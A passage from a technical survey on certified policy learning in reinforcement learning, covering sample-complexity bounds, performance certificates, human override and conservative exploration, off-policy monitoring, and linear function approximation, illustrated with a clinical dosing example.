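where Δₕ(s,a) is the amount by which action a is worse than the best action in s at step h, and wₕ(s,a) is the probability that exploration policy ρ reaches the pair. A pair is expensive if its action is nearly as good as the best one or if even a suitable policy rarely reaches it. The reward collected on the way there does not appear in the formula.

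This is compatible with BPI-UCBVI's rate, which is nearly optimal for the hardest problem of each size. On easier problems, a learner that gives up reward may finish far sooner.

### Sampling a model that disagrees

MOCA's sample complexity also has terms that grow with higher powers of ln(1/δ), which can dominate when δ is very small. Kone and Jamieson designed the PIPS algorithm for this case. It looks for the exactly optimal policy (ε = 0) in tabular problems with a single optimal policy and normally distributed rewards.

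PIPS maintains a posterior, a probability distribution over models of the environment given the data so far. Before each episode, it computes the best policy for its estimated model. It then draws random models from a widened version of the posterior until it finds a model, called the challenger, in which this policy is not optimal. The agent gives itself an artificial reward for visiting the state-action pairs where the challenger and the estimated model differ most. A learning rule gradually shifts the exploration policy towards these pairs, where new data are most likely to show which model is wrong. Occasionally, the agent explores a randomly chosen pair instead.

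The stopping rule uses the same draws. If the current policy is optimal in all of a large number of sampled models, PIPS stops and recommends it, without computing a bound on how far it is from optimal.

The theory compares PIPS with a limit for all algorithms. Γ stands for the information that the best exploration policy gathers per episode against the alternative model that is hardest to rule out. Any correct algorithm needs on average at least

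ln(1/(2.4δ)) / Γ

episodes. If two drugs have mean results that differ by 0.3, with normally distributed outcomes of variance 1, then Γ = 0.3²/8 = 0.01125. At δ = 0.05, no algorithm can stop before about 188 patients on average, and every tenfold reduction of δ adds another 205. Kone and Jamieson prove that PIPS reaches this limit as δ approaches 0.

Their correctness guarantee also holds only in this limit. The chance of a wrong recommendation is at most about δ once δ is small enough, but they don't give that threshold, and they specify the required number of sampled models only up to a constant. So a clinic that uses δ = 0.05 has no proven guarantee. In the experiments, PIPS recommended the optimal policy more often than BPI-UCBVI and two other methods after the same number of episodes, with the largest lead in an environment adapted from *Beyond No Regret*. This is good evidence for the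 sampling rule, but Kone and Jamieson ran all the algorithms without stopping rules, so the experiments don't show when PIPS would stop or how often it would be wrong.

### Avoiding bad outcomes

The certificates so far are for the expected return, which can hide poor results for a few patients. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, replace the expected return of a policy with its entropic value,

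V = (1/β) · ln E[exp(β · total reward)].

A negative β gives more weight to low totals and a positive β to high ones, and V approaches the ordinary return as β approaches 0. This β is unrelated to the logarithmic factors above. In the four-visit clinic, the returns of "always A" and "always B" are 2.125 and 2.752. With β = −1, their entropic values are 1.47 and 2.51. The gap grows from 0.627 to 1.04 because drug A leaves far more patients out of range at every visit.

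Their algorithm, Entropic-BPI, does its calculations with the exponentials Z = exp(βV), for which backward recursion still works. For positive β, it computes an upper bound Z⁺ on the optimal Z and a bound G on how far the current policy's Z falls short of the optimum. G comes from a recursion like BPI-UCBVI's. The policy's own Z is then at least Z⁺ − G, so its gap in entropic value is at most

(1/β) · ln( Z⁺ / (Z⁺ − G) ).

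The algorithm stops when this is at most ε. A mirrored version handles negative β. Dann and colleagues left certificates for risk-sensitive goals to future work, and this method is one way to compute them for tabular problems.

The price is high. For small ε, the number of episodes is of order

(SAH · ln(1/δ) / ε²) · (e^(|β|R) − 1)² / (β² · e^(|β|R)),

where R is the largest total reward that an episode can have. As β approaches 0, the last factor becomes R². In the clinic R is 3, because patients arrive out of range, and at β = −1 the factor is 18 instead of 9. But with R = 20 it is about 485 million instead of 400. Essakine and Vernade also prove a lower bound with the same exponential factor, so a better algorithm could not avoid it on the hardest problems. A few very rare episodes can determine the entropic value, and the agent has to see enough of them.

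### Learning without restarts

An automatic pump that regulates one patient's blood pressure around the clock has no episodes, so the agent can't return to a start state. The natural goal is the long-run average reward, here the fraction of time the patient's blood pressure is in range. *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (Wang, 2026) gives an identification algorithm for this setting. The algorithm assumes that the reward table is known and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

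The algorithm makes a series of attempts with growing budgets. In each attempt, it first explores, favoring rarely visited state-action pairs. The visit counts determine how many samples it will request from each pair, so that it doesn't request many from pairs that are hard to reach. It then collects fresh samples and computes an upper bound U on the best possible average reward and a lower bound L on the average reward of a specific policy from *every* starting state. If U − L ≤ ε, it accepts the policy. Otherwise it discards its data and begins the next attempt from its current state.

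With high probability, the total number of steps, including failed attempts, is at most of order

D · Σ min(d, D) + SA(B + 1)/ε² + SAD/ε,

apart from logarithms. D is the diameter, the expected time to get between the two states that are furthest apart under the best route. The sum runs over all state-action pairs, and d is the number of possible next states for each pair. B measures how much the starting state matters in the long run under an optimal policy, and is at most D. The algorithm needs to know none of these quantities beforehand.

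For small ε, the total is at most of order SAD/ε². *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* had achieved SAD²/ε² and left open whether SAD/ε² was possible. Wang also proves that, for small enough ε, even an agent that can sample any state-action pair at will needs about SAD/ε² samples in the worst case. Having to travel between states therefore adds at most logarithmic factors on the hardest problems.

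### Several goals at once

A hospital may want a separate policy for each of M known reward functions, for example with different penalties for side effects. Learning them one after another would multiply the number of episodes by M. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* shows that about

SAH³ · ln(M) / ε²

episodes suffice, apart from logarithms, because the patients respond to the drugs in the same way whatever the hospital rewards. For 100 reward functions, ln(M) is only 4.6.

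This algorithm gives more episodes to reward functions with larger uncertainty, measured by the gap between an optimistic and a cautious estimate. In each phase, the agent picks a reward function at random before every episode and plays an optimistic policy for it. It then replays each of these policies eight times to get fresh data for the cautious estimate. For the next phase, it multiplies each reward function's probability of selection by exp((v⁺ − v⁻)/H), where v⁺ and v⁻ are the function's average optimistic and cautious estimates, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

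The algorithm has no stopping rule. The theorem fixes the number of episodes in advance, up to an unspecified constant, and the algorithm returns a random mixture of all the policies it computed for each goal. As discussed earlier, a single difference v⁺ − v⁻ can be too small, so a user could not safely stop when all the differences fall below ε.

### When the budget runs out first

If a user has to stop before BPI-UCBVI's stopping rule is satisfied, the certificate is still valid, because with probability at least 1 − δ, G bounds the current policy's gap after every episode simultaneously. If she wanted ε = 0.1 but the money runs out at G = 0.3, her policy is certified to be within 0.3 of optimal, and it may already be within 0.1. If an earlier policy had a smaller G, she can use that one.

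With BPI-UCRL, the user can combine bounds from different episodes, since every U and L bounds the same optimal return. If the lowest U so far was 2.9 and the highest L was 2.7, the policy with the lower bound of 2.7 is within 0.2 of optimal, even if U − L was never that small after a single episode. The certificate in Entropic-BPI also remains valid at any stopping time. Wang's algorithm computes its bounds only after it has collected a full set of samples, so if she stopped before then, she would have to rely on the last attempt that collected a full set.

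Before PIPS stops, a user knows only that some sampled model conflicted with the current policy, not how much worse than optimal the policy might be. The guarantee for several reward functions applies only after the full number of episodes, so an interrupted run has no proven bound.

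## How would a person monitor a learning agent by its certificates and step in?

An agent learning in a simulator can run until its stopping rule is satisfied, but if it learns while treating real patients, someone has to decide before each one whether to let its policy run. Dann and colleagues propose that when the certificate is poor, a clinician can choose that patient's treatment instead, or, in automated customer service, the company can let the agent serve the customer at a lower price. Steier suggests a deployment gate, which means releasing a policy only when its certificate falls below a chosen tolerance and gathering more data until then.

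These responses have different effects on learning. Lowering the price still lets the agent run its episode and collect the data. A gate holds back the policy while data come from another source, such as a pilot study. An override replaces the agent's episode with another one, which can stop the agent from learning at all.

### A rule with a fallback

Suppose a clinic's usual treatment works for half of its patients, so its fallback has an expected return of 0.50. As a simple rule, the clinician could let the agent's policy run only if the lower end of its return certificate is at least 0.50. In the earlier two-armed example, the lower ends were 0.557 for arm A and 0.339 for arm B. The optimistic learner proposes B, so the clinician overrides it. She would have allowed A.

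Because the certificates hold jointly, with probability at least 1 − δ no patient receives a treatment whose expected result is below 0.50. But the rule is strict enough to exclude arm B, which has averaged 0.60 so far and may well be better than the fallback. The clinician overrides it because the data can't yet rule out a value as low as 0.339.

The clinic also has to know the value of its fallback. If the 0.50 comes from 500 successes in 1,000 past patients, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper limit of 0.539, and a careful clinic would use that as its threshold. Arm A still passes, though only by 0.018, and the chance that either the limit or a certificate is false can now be as high as 10%. If patients differ, the clinic needs the fallback's value for the particular patient, because an unusual patient may do worse than average on the usual treatment too.

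A clinician can also step in partway through an episode. ORLC computes an interval for every state and step, and the intervals all hold simultaneously. In the example, an out-of-range patient with two visits left had an interval of [0.24, 1.02] on drug B and [0.35, 0.75] on drug A. If the usual treatment is worth 0.30 from that point, the clinician would reject B and could accept A. She can hand the patient back to the agent at the next visit, because the bounds there hold whichever drug the patient took before.

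### How often is the alarm false?

Dann and colleagues tested certificates as an alarm in a simulated contextual bandit with 40 actions and a context of 10 numbers. They ran ORLC-SI, their algorithm for problems with contexts, for 8 million episodes. To save time, they changed the context, policy and certificate only every 1,000 episodes, so the run contains about 8,000 separate decisions.

The certificates had a correlation of 0.88 with the true gaps. Dann and colleagues supposed that a company wants to step in whenever the gap is above 0.2. When the certificate was above 0.2, the true gap was too in just over 42% of cases.

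As long as the certificates are valid, this alarm never misses a gap above 0.2, but almost 58 out of 100 alarms are false. Some of these will be near misses, with a gap of, say, 0.19. If a clinician needs ten minutes to review a case, 100 alarms take 1,000 minutes, or about 24 minutes for each policy that really was too far from optimal. Her total workload depends on how often the alarm goes off, which she can't work out from the 42% figure.

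A correlation of 0.88 can go with so many false alarms because correlation ignores scale. If every certificate were exactly three times the gap, the correlation would be 1, yet an alarm set at 0.2 would go off at any gap above 0.067. A supervisor who knew about the factor of three could set the alarm at 0.6 and still catch every gap above 0.2. But she would need the true gaps to find that factor, and only a simulation provides them. If she raises the threshold to 0.3 without knowing the factor, she gets fewer alarms but loses the guarantee for gaps between 0.2 and 0.3.

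The correlation may also slightly overstate how well the alarm works. Gaps and certificates both tend to shrink as an agent learns, which raises the correlation over a whole run. A supervisor has the harder task of telling good policies from bad ones at the same stage of learning. These figures also come from one representative run on one kind of random problem, so the rate of false alarms could be much higher or lower in another application.

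### What overriding does to learning

ORLC computes its certificates from counts and averages, which don't change if the clinician overrides an episode and the agent records nothing from it. If patients don't differ in context, the agent will then propose the same policy with the same certificate for the next patient, and the clinician will override it again.

In the two-armed example, the agent would propose B forever, so every patient would get the fallback worth 0.50, even though the agent's data already certify that arm A is worth at least 0.557. A clinician who follows the rule strictly would never let a new agent treat anyone, because all its lower ends are 0 before the first patient.

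The clinician could switch to A, the arm with the highest lower end, whenever she rejects B. Patients would do better, but the agent would still learn nothing about B. If B's average stayed at 0.60, its lower end would reach 0.50 after 900 pulls, but B has had only 100 and the rule blocks the other 800.

The agent can also learn from the clinician's own treatments if it adds them to its tables. This narrows the intervals only for the drugs she uses, which are probably the ones the clinic already knows best.

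When patients differ, the agent still learns, but unevenly. Suppose the clinic starts with plenty of data on young patients. The clinician lets the agent treat them and overrides it for the old ones, whose certificates are large. The agent gets better at treating young patients and learns almost nothing about old ones. With ORLC-SI, the slowly growing logarithm can even widen the intervals for old patients.

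#### Validity survives, but the promised rate does not

The certificates remain valid when a person overrides the agent's actions, because the bounds hold after every observation of a state-action pair, whoever chose the action. Overriding changes only how quickly the observations arrive.

This argument requires the clinician to decide before she knows the result, using only information that the agent also has. If she allows drug B only for robust patients and the agent has no record of frailty, the agent will estimate the drug's success rate among robust patients and may issue a false certificate for a frail one. Deleting bad results afterwards would also invalidate the bounds.

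The rate at which certificates shrink depends on a further step in the proof. With high probability, for every state-action pair,

n(s,a) ≥ ½ · Σ wᵢ(s,a) − H · ln(SAH/δ′).

Here n is the number of visits to the pair so far, wᵢ is the expected number of visits under the policy of episode i, the sum runs over all past episodes, and δ′ is a small share of δ. The inequality means that pairs the agent's policies are likely to visit do get visited. If the clinician overrides policy i, wᵢ still adds to the sum on the right but the count on the left may not increase, so after enough overrides the inequality fails.

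In the frozen two-armed example, the agent announces a certificate of 0.522 for every patient. Each certificate is valid, but they sum to 0.522T over T patients, which eventually exceeds any bound of order √T. The number of certificates above 0.5 also grows without limit. The IPOC bound still holds if one counts only the episodes the agent plays, but it then doesn't cover the patients the agent never treats.

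To restart learning, the clinic has to let some uncertain policies run. If it accepted one in ten of the agent's proposals to use B, the missing 800 trials would take 8,000 patients. If the certificates are valid, B's value is at least 0.339, and the trials would produce at most 800 × 0.161 ≈ 129 fewer successes than the fallback.

### Keeping performance near a baseline

Conservative exploration builds such an allowance into the learning algorithm. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies agents whose performance over time must never fall significantly below that of a known baseline policy. For bandits, such an algorithm gets an action from an ordinary low-regret learner. It takes that action only if its accumulated budget is large enough to still meet the constraint afterwards, and otherwise plays the baseline.

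Suppose the clinic requires the total expected result to stay at or above 90% of what the fallback would have achieved, or 0.45 per patient. Each patient on the fallback then adds 0.05 to the budget, and each patient on B, whose lower end is 0.339, uses at most 0.111. After 20 patients on the fallback, the agent can try B nine times. Running all 800 missing trials would require about 1,780 patients on the fallback. Each trial of a completely new drug, with a lower end of 0, uses at most 0.45, which is the amount that nine patients on the fallback add.

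So the agent can keep learning with a lower end that the strict rule would reject. The protection is weaker because good results for earlier patients can offset the risk to later ones. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) also considers checking the constraint only at fixed times, as a manager might do every few days, which gives the agent more freedom between checks.

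Tasks with several steps need more caution. According to the 2020 paper on reinforcement learning, an agent's actions may lead it to a state from which even the baseline performs badly. The agent also can't guarantee that it will never do worse than the baseline, so some tolerance is unavoidable. Starting again with a new patient limits the damage to one episode.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) uses a stricter condition, under which the policy's expected reward can't be much worse than the baseline's in *any* episode. This protects patients less than it appears to, because a policy can satisfy it by drawing lots. If the clinic tolerates a loss of 0.05, the agent can give each patient B with probability 0.31 and the fallback otherwise, since 0.31 × 0.161 is just under 0.05. Every patient has an expected result of at least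 0.45 before the draw, but those who draw B are no better off than under the budget.

All these methods need a baseline to restrict what the agent may try. A certificate alone doesn't restrict exploration. Dann and colleagues describe their approach as showing users the effect of exploration and leaving the choice to them. Constrained MDPs came up earlier with guarantees for the last policy. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains that they put requirements on the *optimal* policy, whereas conservative exploration puts them on the learning process.

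### Monitoring from outside the agent

A supervisor may not want to rely on bounds the agent computes for itself, or the agent may not compute any. If the agent chooses its actions partly at random and records their probabilities, an outsider can use its data to estimate how well a different policy would have done.

Suppose each patient gets a single prescription, and the agent gives drug B with probability 0.25. The supervisor wants to know the return of "always B". She multiplies each result by an importance weight, which is the probability of the prescribed drug under "always B" divided by its probability under the agent's policy. The weight is 1/0.25 = 4 for patients who got B and 0 for everyone else. If B works for 80% of patients, the average weighted result is 0.25 × 4 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is the true return of "always B".

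The weights make the estimate noisier. A single result on "always B" has a variance of 0.16, while a weighted result has a variance of 2.56, so the supervisor needs 16 times as many patients for the same precision. She can reduce the variance with a doubly robust estimate, which predicts each result from a model and applies the weights only to the prediction errors. With a perfect model the variance falls to 0.64, which is still four times 0.16 but is the lowest possible when only a quarter of patients get B. Even with a bad model, the estimate is correct on average if the recorded probabilities are right.

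Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021), built confidence sequences for such estimates, so a supervisor can check them after every patient. They propose using them for "gated deployment", in which the current policy keeps running and collecting data while the system tracks the estimated return of a new policy that is not yet deployed. No patient has to receive the new policy's full treatment plan before there is evidence that it works. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022), extended these methods to doubly robust estimates and to importance weights with no known upper limit.

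#### Keeping the policies that may still be best

Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, uses these sequences to compare a fixed list of m policies. For each policy π, the method computes an interval [L(π), U(π)] with failure probability δ/m, so that all m intervals hold at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. At any moment, the set of policies that may still be optimal is

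{ π : U(π) ≥ the largest L of any policy on the list }.

The supervisor drops a policy once its upper bound is below another policy's lower bound. The two arms from before would both stay, since their upper ends of 0.843 and 0.861 are above 0.557. A third policy with an interval of [0.30, 0.52] would go. With probability at least 1 − δ, the method never drops an optimal policy. If there is a single best policy, the supervisor can stop when only one remains, which takes a number of observations of order

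(ln m + ln ln(1/Δ)) / Δ²,

where Δ is the difference between the best and second-best policies. The list can be long, because m enters only through its logarithm.

The method makes few assumptions about how people respond, but three conditions must hold. Each policy's value must stay the same over time. The supervisor must know the probability with which the agent chose each action. And the agent must have some chance of taking any action that a listed policy would take, a condition called overlap. The bound on the stopping time also requires that the estimates don't keep getting noisier, which holds if the probability of every action always stays above some fixed positive minimum.

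The agents that issue certificates don't satisfy overlap. ORLC is optimistic and never randomises, so it gives all actions but one a probability of 0. Molitor says overlap can fail for this type of algorithm. A clinic would have to add some randomness to such an agent's choices to monitor it from outside.

The list is drawn up in advance, so it also leaves out the learning agent's current policy. The clinic could add a copy of that policy after 1,000 patients, but should judge the copy only on later patients, because the agent learned it from the first 1,000. The method finds only the best policy on the list, which may be much worse than the best possible policy.

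#### Results in simulation and in a field experiment

Molitor simulated studies with ten candidate policies and compared the method with a fixed sample size. That size was just large enough to identify the best policy with 90% probability if it led the second-best by only the margin the researchers had planned for. The method needed about 20% fewer observations on average when the true lead was 25% larger than planned, and about 60% to 80% fewer when the lead was two to three times as large as planned. The simulations covered only leads at least as large as planned. If the lead is smaller, a stopping rule takes longer, and it may never finish if two policies are equally good.

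The method's field test used data from an experiment in which Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey tested ways to reduce the sharing of misinformation among 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria. Molitor compared eight policies, each of which assigns one intervention to everyone.

| Policy | Dropped after about |
|---|---|
| Video training; tips from AfricaCheck | 1,000 users |
| Prompt to suppress emotions | 4,000 users |
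| Prompt to deliberate | 11,000 users |
| No intervention (control) | 13,000 users |
| Prompt to consider accuracy; tips from Facebook; pledge | never |

The accuracy prompt and Facebook's tips, which the original study had found most effective, both remained in the set, as did the pledge. The method would therefore not have given the researchers grounds to end the experiment. They could have used it to stop assigning people to video training after less than a tenth of the experiment, but ruling out doing nothing as the best option took data from 85% of the participants.

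A policy can drop out early because it performs badly or because its interval narrows quickly, so the order in the table is not a ranking. The early exit of video training shows only that some other policy was better, not that video training was worse than no intervention. This was a reanalysis of finished data, so it doesn't show how the experiment would have gone if the researchers had acted on these results during it.

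### How people choose a policy without certificates

In most practical work with neural networks, nobody computes certificates or confidence sequences. A training run produces a long series of policies, and the software returns one of them. Echevarrieta and colleagues reviewed several widely used software libraries and found three ways of choosing:

- **Last:** return the final policy, whatever its quality.
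- **Training data:** return the policy with the best average over recent training episodes, some of which earlier policies may have played.
- **Validation:** pause regularly to test the current policy on separate episodes, and return the one with the best result.

They compared these methods on the training runs they had used to measure setbacks. The training-data method averaged over 50 episodes. Validation used only five episodes per test, and all the tests together took about 20% as much effort as the learning. The table shows how often validation picked the better policy, excluding ties, grouped by the size of the setback on the same scale as before, from 0 (none) to 1.

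| Setback | Validation against last | Validation against training data |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 66% | 75% |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | 95% | 88% |
| Above 0.75 | 100% | 92% |

Validation is clearly worth doing when performance swings a lot, but the simpler methods often do well too. In 20 of the 21 combinations of task and learning phase, the last policy's return was typically more than three-quarters of the way from the worst return so far to the best. The evidence comes from a single learning algorithm, and the researchers chose the number of test episodes and the 20% budget because they gave accurate results on the same tasks.

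Five test episodes can be enough to find a better policy on most occasions, but they give almost no guarantee of how good that policy is. If an episode's total lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality puts a margin of 0.61 on either side of a five-episode average, even for one policy fixed in advance. A clinic also has no simulator, so it would have to run the tests on patients.

### What a certificate does not measure

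Even a valid, narrow certificate covers only the expected total of the specified rewards. A plan that gives every patient two visits in range has the same expected return as one that gives two-thirds of patients three such visits and the rest none, so a supervisor can't tell the plans apart by their certificates. For single-step problems, Waudby-Smith and colleagues also provide confidence bands for the whole reward distribution, which a supervisor could use to check how many patients do very badly.

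Other harms may not be part of the reward. If drug B brings blood pressure into range but makes some patients faint, and the reward counts only visits in range, the agent will learn to prescribe B. As it prescribes B more often, more patients will faint, while its certificate shrinks towards 0.

If the clinic records fainting, it can compute a second certificate that gives an upper bound on the expected number of faints under the agent's policy, because the backward recursion works for any recorded quantity. This bound needs its own share of δ. It would usually be looser than the one for the reward, because the agent isn't optimising fainting, so ORLC's tighter widths don't help. The clinic can't compute such a bound for a harm that nobody records.

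The reward may also misstate the aim. A clinic wants to prevent strokes, and blood pressure at four visits is only a stand-in for that. Suppose the reward for each step differs from its true worth to the patient by at most η. Over H steps, the return of any policy is then wrong by at most ηH. This error can make the agent's policy look better than it is and the truly best policy look worse, so a certificate of ε guarantees only that

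true gap ≤ ε + 2ηH.

With H = 4 and η = 0.1, the true gap can be as large as 0.9 when the certificate is 0.1. More episodes reduce ε but not the second term, because the agent's data contain only the rewards it was given. To estimate η, the clinic would have to follow up its patients and count the strokes.

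## Do certificates survive large state spaces and neural networks?

ORLC learns about a state only by visiting it many times. This is easy in the blood-pressure clinic, where the state is just whether the pressure is in range. Suppose the clinic instead recorded ten measurements at each visit, such as age, weight and kidney function, each in ten bands. There would be 10¹⁰ possible states, and most patients would arrive in a state that no earlier patient had been in. The count for such a state is 0, so the confidence width stays at its cap and the agent issues a certificate of H for each of these patients.

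Coarser bands would make states repeat, but they could merge patients who respond differently, and then the Markov property would fail. The alternative is to assume that similar patients respond similarly, with "similar" and "similarly" defined precisely, so that one patient's result is evidence about another's.

### Learning from patients who are only similar

ORLC-SI, the algorithm of Dann and colleagues for problems with contexts, makes such an assumption: rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the patient's record x. If the expected reward for some state and action is xᵀθ, with unknown weights θ, the agent's least-squares estimate, with a small penalty λ, is

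θ̂ = N⁻¹ Σ xᵢrᵢ, where N = λI + Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ.

The sums run over all earlier occasions on which it took that action in that state.

The agent also needs to know how wrong θ̂ can be. With high probability, at all times at once, the true θ satisfies

√( (θ − θ̂)ᵀN(θ − θ̂) ) ≤ β, where β = √λ · ξ + √( ½ ln(1/δ′) + ¼ ln(det N / det λI) ).

Here ξ is a known limit on the size of the weights, δ′ is a small share of δ, and the determinant det N grows as data accumulate. The set of all θ that satisfy the inequality is an ellipsoid around θ̂. It is thin in directions that the past records cover well and long in the others. Over this whole set, the prediction for the current patient differs from xᵀθ̂ by at most

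β · √(xᵀN⁻¹x),

which is the confidence width that goes into the backward recursion. It holds for whatever patient comes next, even if an adversary picks the patients.

The certificates shrink even if no two patients are alike, because records of d numbers have at most d independent directions, and each unfamiliar record makes its own direction more familiar. A standard lemma shows that if every record x has Euclidean norm at most 1, the sum of min(1, xᵀN⁻¹x) over T patients is at most 2d · ln(1 + T/(dλ)). With d = 10, λ = 1 and a million patients, the bound is about 230, or an average of 0.00023 per patient.

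From this, Dann and colleagues derive that the certificates of the first T episodes sum to at most about

d · √(S³AH⁴T),

apart from constants, logarithms and the choice of λ, where d is now the combined length of the records for rewards and for transitions. In a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and d = 10, this bound keeps the average certificate below the vacuous value of 5 only after 10 million episodes. So the contexts may vary endlessly, but the states still have to be few. In their experiments, Dann and colleagues used a variant that also requires the probabilities of the next states to sum to 1. It has the same proven rate and gave better estimates.

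### The drug that keeps coming back

The earlier counterexample, in which young and old patients alternate, has a single step and two drugs. Because of it, ORLC-SI has only the cumulative version of the IPOC bound. We can represent a young patient by the record (0.8, 0.2) and an old patient by (0.2, 0.8). Drug 1's reward is the first number in the record and drug 2's is the second, so drug 1 is better by 0.6 for young patients and drug 2 is better by 0.6 for old patients. The rewards are deterministic, and the linear model is exactly right.

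The logarithm that keeps widening drug 2's interval for young patients is the ln det N in β, which grows with every old patient who takes the drug. The other factor in the width, √(xᵀN⁻¹x), can't make up for this. Old patients' records all point the same way, and a young patient's record has a part that points elsewhere. However many old patients take the drug, that part keeps xᵀN⁻¹x above some fixed positive number. The agent therefore never stops giving drug 2 to young patients for good. (The published proof treats N as a diagonal matrix, which is exact only if the two records are at right angles, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

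The retries are rare. With λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and 40 young patients already treated with drug 2, the next young patient gets drug 2 after about 250,000 old patients have taken it, and the two after that get it at about 500,000 and one million. Each time, the agent outputs a certificate of about 0.8, while the true gap is 0.6.

Every certificate in this example is true, and a few large ones among millions hardly change the sum. The mistake version fails because large certificates keep appearing indefinitely. This result applies to ORLC-SI and its ellipsoids and doesn't rule out a mistake bound for another algorithm, though Dann and colleagues expected such a bound to need entirely different estimators and confidence bounds.

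### Sorting the data into levels

In *Uniform-PAC Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, He, Zhou and Gu (2021) traced the same fault in OFUL, a standard algorithm for linear bandits, to the same growing logarithm. To fix it, they kept the ellipsoids but changed which data go into each one.

UPAC-OFUL assigns each observation to one of a series of levels, each with its own matrix N and its own estimate. A new observation goes to the lowest level l at which √(xᵀN⁻¹x) is still above 2⁻ˡ, meaning that it is still unfamiliar by that level's standard. Each level therefore receives at most on the order of d · l · 4ˡ observations, and its β depends on l and no longer on how many patients the clinic has treated. The agent rates an action by the smallest of the upper bounds from all levels.

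In the example with two drugs, old patients on drug 2 soon become familiar at level 1, so their data go to level 2, then level 3, and so on. The lower levels stop changing, so old patients can no longer widen drug 2's interval for young patients. He et al. prove that the number of rounds with a gap above ε is at most of order d²/ε² for all ε at once, which makes the algorithm Uniform-PAC.

The method also extends to linear MDPs, where each state-action pair has a known list of d features, and rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. Under this assumption, the bound doesn't depend on the number of states, which can be infinite. The algorithm for this case, FLUTE, has a gap above ε in at most about d³H⁵/ε² episodes. For d = 10, H = 5 and ε = 0.5, that is 12.5 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

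Wu, He and Gu (2023), in *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension*, went beyond linear models. Their agent is given only a class F that contains the true function. It keeps every function in F that fits the data well enough, and its width for an action is the difference between the highest and lowest values these functions give that action. Whether these widths shrink depends on how well data at some inputs determine the value at others, which the eluder dimension measures. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, two functions in F can nearly agree on all the earlier inputs and yet differ on that one. For linear functions it is about d. If d_E is the eluder dimension and d_K measures the size of F, the number of rounds with a gap above ε is at most about d_K · d_E/ε² for bandits, and H³ · d_K · d_E/ε² for problems with H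 steps.

None of these algorithms outputs a certificate, but adding one would be easy in bandit problems. Wu and colleagues' proof bounds the gap by a width that the agent already computes to find the right level for the observation. This calculation doesn't use the reward, so the agent could do it before acting and output the smallest width over the levels as its certificate. Their count of large gaps also applies to these widths, which would give the mistake bound that ORLC-SI lacks.

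This might be a poor trade for a clinic. Suppose the clinic has two drugs to choose from, but its patients are identical and all take the same one. Each patient's record contains two numbers, and δ = 0.05. With the constants in He and colleagues' theorem, a certificate built this way falls to 0.5 after about 220,000 patients, while ORLC-SI's certificate reaches 0.5 after about 175. Part of the difference comes from loose constants, and part from splitting the data among levels that don't share it.

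The shortcut doesn't work when episodes have several steps. The proofs then bound the gap by the widths at the states the episode visited, plus random errors that are small only in total over many episodes. An agent knows neither before the episode. The algorithms also don't compute a lower bound on the return of the policy they play. One could be added, but FLUTE's β contains an unspecified constant, so its users couldn't calculate the bound's value.

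### When the assumed structure is wrong

All these bounds hold only if the true model or value function lies in the assumed class. This condition, called realizability, is as much a part of the certificate as the failure probability δ.

Suppose a clinic treats equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old patients, and gives each patient one prescription. Drug A works for 50% of every group. Drug B works for 40% of the young, 85% of the middle-aged and 40% of the old. The agent assumes success rates change with age along a straight line. The best straight line through B's three rates is flat, at 55%, so the agent learns to prescribe B to everybody. B is the wrong drug for the young and the old, because it works for 40% of them instead of 50%, a gap of 0.10.

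With ORLC-SI's widths at λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the certificate for these patients falls below 0.10 after about 17,000 patients have taken B. From then on, it is false for two-thirds of all arriving patients. More data make the error larger, because the interval keeps narrowing around 55% and the certificate goes to 0. Nothing in the agent's output changes when the certificates become false.

Steier warns against a common version of this mistake, which is using the last layer of a neural network as the feature list and applying a linear bound to it. Nobody knows whether the true values are linear in those features, and the network has usually learned them from the same data.

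### What a Bellman residual check can find

The evidence against the straight line is in the clinic's own records, and a suitable check would find it. In any MDP, the value of an action equals its expected reward plus the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation. If Q is the agent's fitted value for an action and V its fitted value for a state, the residual of one observed step is

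r + V(next state) − Q(state, action).

If the fitted values are right, the residuals average 0 for every state and action. Steier proposes fitting the values by regularised least squares on data from a random policy, then computing the residuals on held-out data. If the residuals grow with the horizon, the linear class is wrong, and the user needs richer features or another kind of model.

With a single step, the residual is the result minus the prediction. On held-out patients who took drug B, it averages −0.15 for the young, +0.30 for the middle-aged and −0.15 for the old. With 500 patients in each group, the standard error is about 0.02, so these errors are easy to detect.

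Detecting the error requires looking at the groups, though, because the average residual over all patients is exactly 0. The average *squared* residual is 0.2475, but it would still be 0.2025 with perfect predictions, because each individual result is either 0 or 1. A clinic that sees only the 0.2475 can't tell how much of it is error and how much is chance. Wu and colleagues face the same problem when they consider extending their method to broader classes, since they can't determine the expected error from a single observed step.

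If the check finds nothing, that still doesn't certify that the policy is near-optimal. If the true average residual were at most b in size for every state, action and step, the policy that follows the fitted values would have a gap of at most 2bH, and this could be certified without assuming linearity. But the held-out data don't contain every state, and a random policy may hardly ever reach the states that matter to a good one. Small errors also add up over many steps. With 50 steps, residuals of 0.01, which are very hard to distinguish from 0, allow a gap of 1.

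Many of the proofs require not only a good fit but also that the class contain the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for *every* value function in it. Steier notes that this condition, called Bellman completeness, can rarely be checked in practice. So a small residual is fairly weak evidence for a certificate, though a large one is good evidence against it.

### Why disagreement between networks is not a confidence width

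Neural networks don't provide a confidence ellipsoid, so a common substitute is to train several networks on the same problem and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty.

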